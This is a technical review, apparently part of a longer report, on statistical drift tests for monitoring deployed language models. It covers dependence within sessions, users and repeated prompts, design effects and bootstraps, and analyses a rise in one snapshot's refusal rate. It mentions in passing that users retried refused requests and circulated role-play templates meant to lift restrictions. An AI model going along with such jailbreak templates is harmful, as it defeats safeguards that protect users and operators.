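Liu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts*, simulated 10,000 independent observations with 100 changes in the mean. The standard Box-Pierce test for autocorrelation gave a false alarm in all 1,000 runs. The shifts were very large, with means from −5 to 5 and a noise standard deviation of 1, so the result shows the direction of the error but not its likely size in a usage log.

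The test still failed even when it used the exact times of the changes to subtract each segment's mean. False alarm rates ran from about 16% to 42%, depending on the number of lags and the shape of the noise. Subtracting a segment's own mean makes its residuals sum to zero, so they become slightly negatively correlated. With 101 segments in 10,000 observations, the bias at each lag is about −0.01, or one standard error. For a test of a single lag, this bias alone should produce a false alarm rate of 17%, and Liu and colleagues found 17.2% with Gaussian noise.

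The first error matters more for an operator comparing two weeks. Suppose the replies are independent and the refusal rate jumps from 5% to 15% between the weeks. If correlation is measured around the pooled rate of 10%, replies less than a few hundred rows apart have an apparent correlation of about 0.028. Summing 200 lags would add about 11 to the estimated design effect, making the real change harder to detect. Using each week's own mean avoids this, and with only two segments of 20,000 rows the negative bias is negligible. However, it does not correct for shifts within a week, such as one caused by a midweek model update.

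Liu and colleagues offer a test that is unaffected by such shifts, provided they are not too close together. For each of several lags h, the test sums the squared differences between pairs of scores h rows apart. Each change in the mean affects exactly h of these pairs, so its contribution to the sum grows linearly with h. The test then combines the sums so that any part linear in h cancels, which removes the effect of the shifts without estimating when they occurred. In the simulations, the better of two versions of the test had false alarm rates between 3% and 6%.

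The drawback is that the test cannot detect autocovariances that follow a straight line over the lags it uses. Liu and colleagues point out that the autocovariances of fading dependence cannot follow a straight line at every lag, so the test has power if it uses enough lags. But their recommended default uses only lags of up to six rows. In the interleaved log, the correlation is 0.01 at every lag up to 60, which is a flat line, so at the default setting the test would have no power to detect the dependence within sessions.

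## Simulations in which the true answer is known

An operator who tests a real log can't tell whether a rejection is correct, because nobody knows for certain whether the model changed. In a simulation the researcher generates the data, and so knows that any rejection is a false alarm if nothing changed. Simulations also show how well corrections for dependence perform at realistic sample sizes, where large-sample theorems may not apply. But the results hold only for the kind of dependence the researcher built in. For KS and MMD tests, researchers have mostly simulated single autocorrelated series with no sessions, users or prompts.

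### Effective sample sizes on AR(1) series

Zwiers and von Storch used AR(1) series to check a t-test for a mean that uses an effective sample size to correct for autocorrelation. When they supplied the true effective sample size and it was about 30 or less, the test rejected clearly fewer than 5% of true nulls. In practice an analyst has to estimate the effective sample size. To test this case, they simulated 1,000 series for each of 18 combinations of length (15 to 240 values) and autocorrelation (0.3, 0.6 or 0.9). With estimated values, the test generally rejected true nulls too often, especially on short, strongly autocorrelated series, and its rejection rate came close to 5% only when the effective sample size exceeded about 30.

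Lanzante studied the KS test on much longer series. For each of 17 autocorrelations from 0 to 0.95, he generated 1,000 pairs of series from one Gaussian AR(1) process, with 20,000 values in each series. He used the 95th percentile of the KS statistics as the critical value for that autocorrelation. He then ran three tests on further AR(1) data with autocorrelations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9: the ordinary KS test, a KS test with n(1 − r)/(1 + r) in place of n, and a KS test with the simulated critical values.

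Lanzante treats the simulated test's result as correct. He counts a false positive when the ordinary test rejects but the simulated test does not, and a false negative when the simulated test rejects but the effective-size test does not. At autocorrelations typical of daily temperatures, the ordinary test had a false positive rate of roughly 30 to 50%, while the effective-size test had a false negative rate of roughly 5 to 10%.

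These rates measure disagreement between tests, not ordinary false alarms and misses. Lanzante doesn't describe any difference between the synthetic samples, so the simulated test should itself reject in about 5% of comparisons. Adding those rejections gives the ordinary test an actual false alarm rate of about 35 to 55%. If nothing changed, each false negative is a false alarm that the effective-size test avoided, not a missed change. The false negatives confirm that the effective-size test's threshold is too high, but they don't measure its power. Their rate is also hard to interpret, because a simulated test that rejects in 5% of comparisons can't produce false negatives in 10% of them.

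Lanzante's critical values depend only on the lag-1 autocorrelation so, like the short formula for the effective sample size, they would correct almost nothing on a log with interleaved sessions. Lanzante restricts his results to data that resemble an AR(1) series and suggests new simulations for data that don't.

### Scores and labels within conversations

Schessl simulated conversations instead of one long series. Each dataset had 202 conversations with the same lengths as those in Schessl's real corpus, for a total of 11,639 exchanges. Every exchange received a numerical score and a yes/no label, which was "yes" about 24% of the time. Scores and labels were autocorrelated within conversations but unrelated to each other, so any significant correlation was a false alarm. Schessl simulated 5,000 datasets for each of 60 combinations of autocorrelations and label generators.

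| Test at the 5% level | False alarm rate across the 60 settings |
|---|---|
| Pooled test that ignores dependence | 4.7% to 70.6% |
| Bartlett's correction | up to 52.0% |
| Bartlett's correction with label autocorrelation set to 1 | up to 27.3% |
| Bootstrap of whole conversations | 4.7% to 6.3% |
| Regression with standard errors clustered by conversation | 4.6% to 6.4% |

The pooled test's false alarm rate stayed near 5% whenever either the score or the label was independent from one exchange to the next, as Bartlett's formula predicts. The formula failed under strong dependence largely because short conversations gave autocorrelation estimates that were too low. In the setting with the most false alarms, the true autocorrelations were 0.95 for the score and 0.97 for the label, but the average estimates were only about 0.78 and 0.61. Those estimates imply a design effect of 2.8, whereas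 the pooled false alarm rate of 70.6% implies a design effect of about 27, so the correction accounted for only a small part of the extra variance.

Resampling whole conversations avoids these estimates, and it lost little power except for weak effects. Schessl measured power for a criterion that requires significance under both the bootstrap and Bartlett's correction. This criterion detected a correlation of 0.20 in all but one of 24,000 datasets, and a correlation of 0.10 at least 95% of the time in ten of twelve settings. For a correlation of 0.05, power ranged from 100% to 28%, and was lowest under the strongest dependence. Under that dependence, the pooled test detected the same correlation 83% of the time, but it also rejected 61% of true nulls.

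An operator who tests many scores also needs enough resamples. Schessl simulated studies with 113 tests each and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to limit the share of false discoveries. With 2,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is too large for the procedure to report only one or two discoveries. Of 87 simulated studies with exactly one real association, the combined criterion detected that association in only one.

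Schessl's simulation tests correlations, not differences between two periods. Every turn of a conversation that falls within one week has the same week label, so the settings with a label autocorrelation of 0.97 are the closest to a weekly comparison. In those settings, the pooled test's false alarm rate rose from about 10% when the scores had an autocorrelation of 0.2 to about 70% when it was 0.95.

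Schessl simulated conversations that were independent of each other, and none tended to score higher or lower than the rest. Resampling whole conversations should account for such differences in score, but not for dependence between conversations that share a user or a prompt.

### Block and wild bootstraps for KS and MMD

Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*, tested resampling for the one-sample KS test. This test checks whether a series comes from a given family of distributions, such as the normal, when the mean and variance are unknown. They transformed AR(1) series to have normal or gamma distributions and ran 10,000 simulations per setting, with 100 to 800 values in each series.

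For normal data with autocorrelations of up to 0.38, the false alarm rate at the 5% level was between 4.8% and 5.8%. At an autocorrelation of 0.71, it was 7.3% with 100 values and 6.2% with 800. At 0.92, it was 17% with 100 values and still 12% with 800. The power simulations tested normal data against the gamma family and gamma data against the normal family, using distributions with the same mean and variance. With 800 values, the test almost always detected the difference at autocorrelations of up to 0.71. Positive autocorrelation reduced power in smaller samples.

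A two-sample version of the test would probably have higher false alarm rates than these. Fitting the mean and variance removes the two patterns of variation that autocorrelation inflates most. At an autocorrelation of 0.71, the design effect for a mean is 5.8, but the largest design effect among the remaining patterns is about 2.1. A two-sample test has no fitted parameters to remove this variation. A block-bootstrap test of two means would have a false alarm rate of about 27% with 800 values per window, an autocorrelation of 0.92 and the ten-row blocks used by Chandy and colleagues. They leave a two-sample KS version to future work.

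In tests, Politis and White's automatic rule for choosing block length often gave blocks that were far too long, sometimes longer than the series itself. On an interleaved log, however, it would tend to give blocks that are far too short.

The experiments in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* are closer to an operator's problem, because they compare two samples with MMD. One set of experiments used samples of 500 points from a single two-dimensional normal distribution. The points were either independent or came from a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that generates each point from the one before. In each coordinate, successive Gibbs points had a correlation of about 0.88. The false alarm rates at the 5% level were:

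| Samples compared | Permutation test | Wild bootstrap, uncentred | Wild bootstrap, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and independent | 4.0% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Independent and Gibbs | 52.8% | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Gibbs and Gibbs | 68.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

Each rate comes from at least 200 trials, so a measured rate of 10% has a standard error of up to about two percentage points. The uncentred version's results on the dependent samples are therefore consistent with a correct 5% level, while the centred version rejects too often.

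All the tests detected every real difference in this experiment, but the difference was large, with the mean moving by about 1.8 standard deviations along the narrow axis of the distribution. The rise in refusals from 5.0% to 5.6% in the running example is only about 0.03 standard deviations, so this result is little evidence of whether the wild bootstrap would detect it.

The second set of experiments used synthetic sounds, with each observation a list of 20 audio values from one period of the sound wave. The shape of the wave changed slowly from one period to the next. When both sounds came from the same process, the permutation test rejected in at least 96% of trials, so its rejections carried almost no information. The wild bootstrap did much better, but its false alarm rate remained above 5%:

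| Periods in the two samples | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 300 and 200 | 14.5% | 60.0% |
| 600 and 400 | 12.0% | 89.8% |
| 900 and 600 | 11.4% | 99.5% |

This test used the centred version, which the paper's method requires when the samples differ in size. Some of the power at the smallest size therefore comes from a threshold that is too low.

### Users and items in online experiments

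Bakshy and Eckles kept the dependence of real data while ensuring that the null hypothesis was true. They took clicks on Facebook advertisements, search results and News Feed stories, and randomly divided users into groups that had received the same treatment, which online companies call an A/A test. Each dataset provided 500 comparisons between groups that each contained 1% of users.

With two weeks of search data, a bootstrap of single observations gave false alarms in nearly 50% of comparisons, which corresponds to a design effect of about 8.5. Its false alarm rate rose as the data covered more days, because more observations then shared a user or a search result. Resampling whole users gave about the right false alarm rate, while resampling users and search results together was accurate or too cautious. Resampling only search results often gave too many false alarms.

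An operator could run the same check on one week of a log by repeatedly splitting its users at random and testing one half against the other. This would show whether the test handles dependence within users. However, the two halves would share popular prompts, news and a model version, so the check would miss the dependence that matters when prompts or events differ between weeks.

Bakshy and Eckles examined part of this problem by simulating clicks from 2,481 users on 199 advertisements, with an average click rate of about 2%. The treatment had no average effect, but it could make some advertisements more attractive and others less so. When advertisement effects were identical in both groups, resampling users gave about the right false alarm rate. In one setting where the advertisement effects in the two groups had a correlation of 0.75, the same method gave a false alarm rate of 12.5%.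 Resampling users and advertisements together kept the rate slightly below 5%, even when the effects were much less similar.

In a usage log, prompts would take the place of the advertisements, and two weeks would take the place of the two groups. Template effects can differ between weeks without any change in the model, as with the earlier template for summarizing headlines. But the model could also change, raising refusals on some templates and lowering them on others. A rejection would then be a false alarm about the average refusal rate, even though the model's behaviour had changed. Comparing refusal rates by template would help the operator find the change, but would not by itself show whether new content or a new model caused it.

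The original study also simulated groups that saw different advertisements, which would resemble a change in the mix of prompts. Bakshy and Eckles later withdrew those results because of a software error. They did not measure power in any of their experiments.

### Sessions and prompt reuse together

No simulation discussed here combines sessions and repeated prompts in a test for change between two periods. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with KS, MMD and other detectors, but drew each day's data at random from a fixed census dataset. KS raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 on average, and detected the strongest shifts on up to 90% of days. MMD with default settings detected almost none. Because the rows were independent, these results don't show how clustering would change the detection and false alarm rates.

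| Simulation | Compares two samples | Users or sessions | Repeated prompts or items | Measures power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanzante | Yes | No | No | No |
| Schessl | No | Conversations | No | Yes |
| Chandy and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bakshy and Eckles | Yes, at the same time | Users | Items | No |
| Singh | Yes | No | No | Yes |

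The combination occurs in real chat logs. *RAW* (2026), an analysis of refusals in public logs, notes that the same users submit many conversations and often resubmit nearly identical prompts. It compares standard errors clustered by user with those clustered by groups of similar prompts, but doesn't simulate a drift test.

In the existing simulations, resampling conversations or users kept false alarms near 5% when those units were independent, even when dependence within them was strong. The block and wild bootstraps, which require the analyst to set a length for the dependence, were consistently less reliable when dependence was strong. Neither result covers a log in which sessions share prompts.

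For a difference in refusal rates, we can estimate the results of such a simulation by calculation. The table does this for the earlier example with sessions of five replies and 200 templates. It gives the false alarm rate at the 5% level, then the power to detect a true rise from 5.0% to 5.6%. The columns differ in how similar the template effects are in the two weeks.

| Clustering in the standard error | Identical effects | Correlation of 0.75 | Unrelated effects |
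|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% / 69% | 23% / 67% | 34% / 65% |
| Sessions | 5% / 44% | 8% / 44% | 16% / 46% |
| Sessions and templates, by two-way bootstrap | 1% / 18% | 1% / 17% | 2% / 14% |
| Same bootstrap minus twice the naive variance | 5% / 44% | 5% / 37% | 5% / 26% |

The two-way bootstrap prevents the extra false alarms that session resampling produces when template effects change, but it greatly reduces power. Owen's subtraction recovers much of the lost power. The calculation assumes equal cluster sizes, a normally distributed difference and accurate variance estimates. For KS and MMD, the operator would need a simulation that includes both kinds of cluster.

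## How dependent real conversation logs are

The running example assumed a correlation of 0.3 between refusals in the same session, but the naive test's rejection holds only if that correlation is below about 0.22. Researchers have measured dependence in several collections of real conversations. Most of these studies examined correlations or causal effects rather than a difference between two weeks, so an operator needs to convert their results before using them.

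### Autocorrelation and the construction of a score

Schessl studied 202 conversations that four German-speaking users had with ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. The conversations contain 11,639 exchanges, 79% of them from one user. For each of 66 scores, Schessl calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation within every conversation and averaged the results. The averages ranged from −0.393 to 0.922.

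Much of this range comes from how each score uses earlier exchanges. Running totals had an average autocorrelation of 0.91, because each value contains all the earlier ones. The average was 0.17 for scores that measure how far the text's embedding moves from one exchange to the next. The lowest value, −0.393, was for the change in a compression-based score between consecutive exchanges. An unusually high score makes one change positive and the next negative, so neighbouring changes tend to have opposite signs.

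Smoothing also creates autocorrelation. When Schessl replaced one score with a moving average that gave more weight to recent exchanges, the autocorrelation rose from 0.091 to 0.653. An operator should therefore run a drift test on the original scores rather than a smoothed series from a dashboard.

An AI judge can add dependence to the labels it produces. In this corpus, a judge model labelled each reply as manipulative or not, and the label had a median autocorrelation of 0.35 within conversations. Some of that autocorrelation may come from the judge rather than the replies, because the judge read a summary of the whole conversation and labelled exchanges in batches of 30. Scoring each reply in a separate request would reduce that risk.

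### Differences between conversations

Schessl tested 113 pairs of a score and a label for correlation. Ordinary tests that pooled all the exchanges found 65 significant correlations, even after adjustment for the number of tests. Only 35 of these remained significant when both Bartlett's correction and a bootstrap of whole conversations had to confirm the result. All 65 remained significant under Bartlett's correction alone, so the bootstrap eliminated the other 30.

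The other 30 associations are not necessarily false, since the stricter criterion also has less power. The share that failed also depends on data handling, and it fell from 46% to 36% when Schessl kept the default values that some scores take at the start of a conversation. Schessl also searched 152 of the conversations for associations and tested the results on 36 others. Ten of the 35 associations that had passed the corrected test replicated, compared with two of the 21 that had passed only the pooled test. This favours the correction, but the numbers are small and the same user dominated both sets of conversations.

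Bartlett's correction removed nothing because it doesn't account for differences between conversation averages. Some conversations were about cooking or travel and others were adversarial, so the proportion of replies with the manipulation label varied widely between conversations. These differences made up 40% of the label's total variation. According to Schessl, an autocorrelation of 0.35 would produce a share of only 3.5% if there were no lasting differences between conversations.

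These shares give the intraclass correlation needed for the running example. With 202 conversations and 11,639 exchanges, the manipulation label's share of 40% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between two exchanges in the same conversation. For movement of the embedding between exchanges, the share is 12.7% and the correlation is about 0.11. At the mean length of 58 exchanges, the manipulation label has a design effect of about 23, whereas the lag-1 formula gives about 2. The 11,639 labels therefore measure the overall rate of manipulation about as precisely as 500 independent labels would. The actual precision is probably lower, because the conversations vary widely in length.

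In the running example, where sessions have five replies, a correlation of 0.39 would reduce z from 2.68 to 1.67 (p about 0.09), while a correlation of 0.11 would reduce it only to 2.23 (p about 0.03). Two scores from the same log can therefore lead to opposite decisions about the same gap. Neither score measures refusals, and four users are too few to represent a product's customers, but the assumed correlation of 0.3 is at least plausible.

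The bootstrap can greatly weaken the evidence for an association. For example, a running total that Schessl calls "Toughness" had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label over 11,395 exchanges. Bartlett's formula reduced these to an effective sample size of 6,260, which left the correlation overwhelmingly significant. The bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.059, about what 100 independent observations with the same correlation would give. After Schessl subtracted each conversation's own averages, the correlation fell to 0.024. Conversations with high totals contained more manipulation, but within a conversation the total and the label were almost unrelated.

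A score's autocorrelation also did little to predict which results would fail. About 47% of the pooled associations failed among scores with an autocorrelation up to 0.25, compared with 45% among scores with a higher autocorrelation. A low autocorrelation therefore doesn't show that a pooled test is safe.

A much larger dataset shows the same pattern in users' messages. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used an AI model to label whether users checked or challenged the previous answer. It covered about 489,000 replies in 98,000 conversations from WildChat and ShareChat, two public collections of chat logs. Checking and challenging were much more common in some conversations than in others. Such replies also tended to follow one another, but this tendency was much smaller once Biswas and Lin separated it from the differences between conversations.

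Their WildChat conversations averaged only 3.3 such replies, compared with 58 exchanges in Schessl's corpus. At that length, a correlation of 0.39 would produce a design effect of 1.9 instead of 23. An intraclass correlation from one product is therefore of little use to other operators unless they know the lengths of their own sessions.

### Conversations between people

Schessl repeated the analysis on three public collections of dialogue between people. DailyDialog has written everyday conversations, MELD has scenes from a television series, and Switchboard has telephone calls. Of the 53 associations that passed the pooled tests, 52 also passed the corrected ones.

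The tests agreed partly because the labels in these collections had almost no positive autocorrelation. In DailyDialog, for example, the label for questions had an autocorrelation of about −0.35, since people usually follow a question with an answer. The collections also have more than 1,000 conversations each. With that much data, an association can remain significant even if its true standard error is considerably larger than the pooled one. The agreement therefore doesn't prove that the utterances were independent.

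Schessl measured the change in precision directly on AnnoMI, a collection of 133 transcripts of demonstration counselling sessions. For each of 24 correlations between a measure of the text and an expert's label, Schessl calculated two confidence intervals, one by resampling single utterances and one by resampling whole video recordings. Resampling recordings gave a wider interval in 23 cases, by a median factor of 1.725. Squaring that factor gives a design effect of about 3.

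Utterance length is the measure closest to an operator's scores. It had almost no autocorrelation within recordings, yet its three intervals widened by factors of 1.5 to 1.9, which correspond to design effects of 2.3 to 3.5. The design effect reached 16 for running totals of length.

### Users who come back

Conversations started by the same person also resemble each other. In *RAW*, Pavel Kireyev measured the consequences for one estimate, the effect of a refusal on whether the user sends another message. He compared conversations that opened with similar prompts, some of which the model refused and some of which it answered. The conversations came from WildChat, a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public website where visitors tried different models.

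Kireyev analysed each model separately and calculated up to three confidence intervals for each estimate. The first treats all conversations as independent. The second allows for correlation between conversations from the same user, whom he identified by a scrambled IP address. The third allows for correlation between conversations that open with nearly identical prompts. The estimate is the same in all three, so squaring the ratio of two interval widths gives a design effect.

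For GPT-3.5-turbo on WildChat, clustering by user to account for repeated users multiplied the standard error by 6.55. The design effect is therefore about 43, so 29,936 conversations give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. When conversations were treated as independent, the interval for the effect of refusals ran from +6.0 to +10.3 percentage points, which would mean that refusals made users more likely to continue. With clustering, it ran from −5.9 to +22.2 points, so the data were compatible with an effect in either direction.

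The table gives approximate design effects, calculated from the published intervals, for this and six other WildChat samples. All seven samples contain only conversations whose opening prompt received at least a slight warning from a moderation system.

| Model | Conversations | Users | Conversations from repeat users | Design effect, by user | Design effect, by similar prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
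| GPT-3.5-turbo | 29,936 | 10,130 | 76% | 43 | 13 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | 36,410 | 4,483 | 93% | 28 | 17 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 21,400 | 3,929 | 88% | 7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | 24,769 | 3,676 | 92% | 5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19,231 | 4,270 | 80% | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20,690 | 1,017 | 96% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14,966 | 10,399 | 34% | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Repeated use is a poor predictor of the design effect. GPT-4.1-mini had about 20 conversations per user and a design effect of 1.6, while GPT-3.5-turbo had three per user and a design effect of 43. Repeated use reduces precision only if a user's conversations resemble each other in whatever the estimate measures.

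A few users also had far more than the average of three conversations. A design effect can't exceed the average cluster size when each conversation is weighted by its contribution to the variance. In the GPT-3.5-turbo sample, the conversations that contribute most to the variance must therefore come from users with at least 43 conversations on average. Kireyev's examination of what users sent after a refusal is consistent with this. In this sample, 41% of the next messages were empty, which made the model produce another reply. Of the rest, 78% repeated the refused request or tried harder to get around the refusal.

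The figure of 43 applies only to Kireyev's causal estimate. His method weights some conversations much more heavily than others, and its outcome is what the user did rather than what the model wrote, so the design effect for the refusal rate in the same sample could be higher or lower. *RAW* uses only the first reply in each conversation, so an operator who scores every reply would also have to account for correlation between replies in the same conversation. An operator who compares two weeks would benefit from users who appear in both, because their lasting habits partly cancel in the comparison.

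For the four models from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the design effects were between 1.0 and about 1.1. These values account only for dependence between similar prompts, because the dataset has no user identifiers, so they are not evidence that its users were independent. Even in WildChat, an IP address only roughly identifies a user, since several people can share one address and one person can use several.

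### Repeated prompts

In Kireyev's main analysis of nine WildChat samples, clustering by prompt produced the wider interval for four and clustering by user for the other five. An operator therefore can't assume that clustering by user accounts for prompt reuse. But the two kinds of cluster overlap, because people often send the same prompt again. In the three largest samples, between 77% and 84% of the pairs that Kireyev matched for similar prompts shared an IP address. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 455 of 739 matched pairs were almost word-for-word identical.

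Kireyev selected the pairs for their similarity, so these percentages do not measure how often prompts are reused across the whole log. The prompt-clustered intervals give a better indication of that. The design effect of 17 for GPT-4-Turbo means that groups of nearly identical prompts contained at least 17 conversations on average, again weighted by contribution to the variance. Some of these groups come from templates that circulate among users, such as instructions for the model to play a character without restrictions.

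One prompt in that sample, a request for an episode of a cartoon series, appeared word for word in ten conversations. The model refused nine times and answered once, although it refused only 16% of the opening prompts in the sample. This is a strong prompt effect, but ten copies have little influence on a log of 36,410 conversations. If every other prompt were unique, they would raise the average cluster size, Σm²/Σm, from 1 to 1.0025. A prompt with 1,000 copies would instead raise it to about 28. To judge whether reuse matters, an operator therefore needs this average as well as the share of conversations with a repeated prompt.

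Statistics on repeated text from the software that runs a model can be a misleading measure of dependence. The software often stores its calculations for the beginning of a request and reuses them when another request begins the same way. Suppose an application sends 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of standing instructions with every request, and each session has five 100-token questions, each with a 200-token reply. Each request also contains the session's earlier exchanges. If the software has already stored the standing instructions, about 92% of the tokens it receives in a session are repeats, even if nobody asks the same question twice.

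Repeating the beginning of a request affects the log differently from repeating the whole prompt. Standing instructions that accompany every request add nothing to the design effect, because they don't make some replies more alike than others. If several applications with different instructions share one log, though, each application forms a cluster. Earlier exchanges in a session are also repeated at the start of later requests, but they connect only the replies in that session, which session clustering already covers. To measure how often whole prompts are reused, the operator has to compare the users' messages without the text that the application adds.

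### Tokens within a reply

Some monitoring methods score each token instead of the whole reply. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, measured token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They calculated its lag-1 autocorrelation in 18,705 answers from ten models. The median was 0.061, and 15.8% of the answers had an autocorrelation above 0.3 or below −0.3.

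About 80% of the answers had an autocorrelation within the range expected from independent tokens. But that range is wide for short answers, from −0.44 to 0.44 with 20 tokens, so even considerable dependence could go unnoticed.

The KS test is distribution-free only when the observations are independent. In Lanzante's simulations of autocorrelated series, its false alarm rate was far above the nominal level. Villani and colleagues are therefore incorrect to conclude that the test keeps its false alarm rate because it is distribution-free, and that dependence only reduces its power somewhat.

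At the median autocorrelation of 0.061, the error would be small. In a long Gaussian AR(1) series with that autocorrelation, the design effect at the median of the series' values would be 1.08, which suggests a false alarm rate of about 7% at a nominal level of 5%. At an autocorrelation of 0.3, the design effect would be 1.55 and the false alarm rate about 18%.

Differences between answers may be a larger problem, as differences between conversations were in Schessl's corpus. Villani and colleagues pooled tokens from many answers and used the KS test to compare correct answers with false ones. Some questions probably leave a model uncertain throughout its answer, and autocorrelation within answers doesn't capture this, so the p-values from the pooled tests are likely too small. An operator can avoid the problem by averaging entropy over each reply, which leaves only the dependence between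 replies.

### Dependence by score and grouping

The design effects in this table are for different quantities. The German chat corpus values are for the average of a score, at the mean conversation length. The AnnoMI values are for a correlation with a label, and the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M values are for the causal effect of a refusal. The token entropy value is for an average over tokens and accounts only for autocorrelation.

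| Score or estimate | Data | Grouping | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's label for manipulation | German chat corpus | Conversation | 0.35 | 23 |
| Movement of the embedding between exchanges | German chat corpus | Conversation | 0.09 | 7 |
| Running totals | German chat corpus | Conversation | 0.9 | 32 to 35 |
| Utterance length | AnnoMI | Recording | Near 0 | 2.3 to 3.5 |
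| Running total of utterance length | AnnoMI | Recording | – | 3.2 to 16 |
| Effect of a refusal | WildChat, nine samples | User | – | 1.4 to 43 |
| Effect of a refusal | WildChat, nine samples | Similar opening prompt | – | 1.5 to 17 |
| Effect of a refusal | LMSYS-Chat-1M, four samples | Similar opening prompt | – | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Token entropy | Answers to test questions | Neighbouring tokens | 0.06 | 1.1 |

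## Apparent and real changes in deployed models

In Kireyev's study of refusals, one model's behaviour shifted greatly while its name and version stayed the same. In the largest WildChat sample in *RAW*, with 36,410 conversations from one pinned snapshot of GPT-4-Turbo, the refusal rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024.

Clustering is unlikely to explain the rise. If the conversations were spread evenly over the five months, each month had about 7,300. The design effect for users in this sample was 28, though for a different quantity. With that value, each month is worth about 260 independent conversations, and the difference still has a z of about 5.3. The design effect would have to exceed 200 for z to fall below 1.96. A test corrected for dependence would therefore correctly detect a change in the snapshot's output, but it couldn't show whether the model or the prompts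 caused it.

### Why the snapshot refused more

Kireyev attributes the rise to the prompts. He trained a classifier to predict refusals from each opening prompt's embedding and risk score, then trained it again with the date as an extra input. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one, was about 0.90, and adding the date changed it by less than 0.001. If the snapshot had become stricter with the same prompts, the date should have improved the predictions.

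A rough calculation suggests that the date should have raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 if the prompts had stayed the same and the model had caused the whole rise. An increase just under 0.001 would be consistent with the model having caused about three of the 17 points. The calculation assumes steady traffic and prompts whose content is unrelated to their date.

The second assumption is doubtful, because similar prompts tend to arrive together. When Kireyev paired refused prompts with similar answered ones in his three largest samples, 85 to 96% of the pairs came from a single month. If a template circulated only in March, its text already identifies the date, so adding the date to the classifier changes nothing. The result would be the same whether the template was riskier than earlier prompts or the snapshot had become stricter by March.

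Other explanations are easier to limit. At least 99.7% of the conversations carry the same exact model identifier, and at least 99.6% used the same sampling settings. Kireyev labelled the replies afterwards, so the judge did not change between November and March. But a second judge labelled any reply that a content filter blocked the first from seeing, and the two judges agree on only 89% of replies. If later prompts were more explicit, the second judge may have labelled more of the later replies. Even with the same identifier, the software running the weights may have changed.

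The prompts probably caused most of the rise, but the evidence doesn't rule out a change in how the snapshot handled prompts that appeared only late in the period. Changes in traffic can greatly affect a fixed model's performance. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examined 192 real shifts in prompts between periods, user groups and regions, and reported an average performance loss of 73%. The study trained 81 models of its own and focused mainly on models for narrow uses, so a general assistant may be less sensitive to such shifts.

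### When only the mix of prompts changes

In the running example, a rise in the share of sensitive prompts from 10% to 11.5% would be enough to explain all 120 extra refusals, as these counts show:

| Prompts | Replies, week 1 | Refusals, week 1 | Replies, week 2 | Refusals, week 2 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2,000 | 820 | 2,300 | 943 | 41% in both weeks |
| Ordinary | 18,000 | 180 | 17,700 | 177 | 1% in both weeks |
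| All | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,120 | 5.0%, then 5.6% |

The naive test on the bottom row again gives a z of 2.68. Stratifying means finding the change within each category and then averaging those changes with fixed weights, as with the 200 templates earlier. The weights can be each category's share of the two weeks combined. Here the change is zero in both categories, so the adjusted change is zero.

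Stratifying can also make a comparison more precise. If replies are independent within each category, the standard error of the adjusted change is 0.187 points, compared with 0.224 for the raw change. Removing the variance between categories improves precision as much as collecting about 40% more data. The gain is larger if each session stays in one category. Differences between categories then create a within-session correlation of 0.31, which would account for all of the 0.3 assumed earlier, so stratifying also removes the session dependence and roughly triples the effective sample size.

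A change in the mix of prompts can also hide a change in the model. Suppose sensitive prompts fall from 10% to 8.5% of traffic while the model's refusal rate on them rises from 41% to 48%. The overall refusal rate stays at 5.0%, but a naive test on the sensitive prompts alone gives a z of about 4.3.

Stratifying works only if the mix of prompts within each category is stable. Kireyev sorted prompts into ten bands by risk score. In the riskiest band, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11% of prompts, while the November 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-4-Turbo refused 42% and 26%. These differences may come from changes between versions, but the band covers every score from 0.571 up, and people may have sent different prompts to each version. Narrower categories reduce this problem, but each contains fewer replies, and some may have none in one of the weeks.

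### Reweighting and overlap

With many kinds of prompt, an operator can reweight the first week to resemble the second. Each first-week reply gets the weight

w(x) = q₂(x)/q₁(x)

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of prompt type x in the two weeks. For embeddings, the operator can train a classifier to estimate e(x), the probability that a prompt came from the second week. With equal windows, the weight is e(x)/(1 − e(x)).

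Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to (Σw)²/Σw², another formula associated with Kish. In the two-category example, the cost depends on how far the mix moves from its original 10% sensitive prompts:

| Sensitive share in week 2 | Weight of a sensitive reply from week 1 | Effective size of week 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 1.15 | 19,950 |
| 20% | 2 | 18,000 |
| 50% | 5 | 7,200 |
| 90% | 9 | 2,470 |

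This formula accounts only for the weights. Dependence between replies reduces the effective sample size further. A strong link between prompts and scores can offset some of the loss, as in the stratified comparison.

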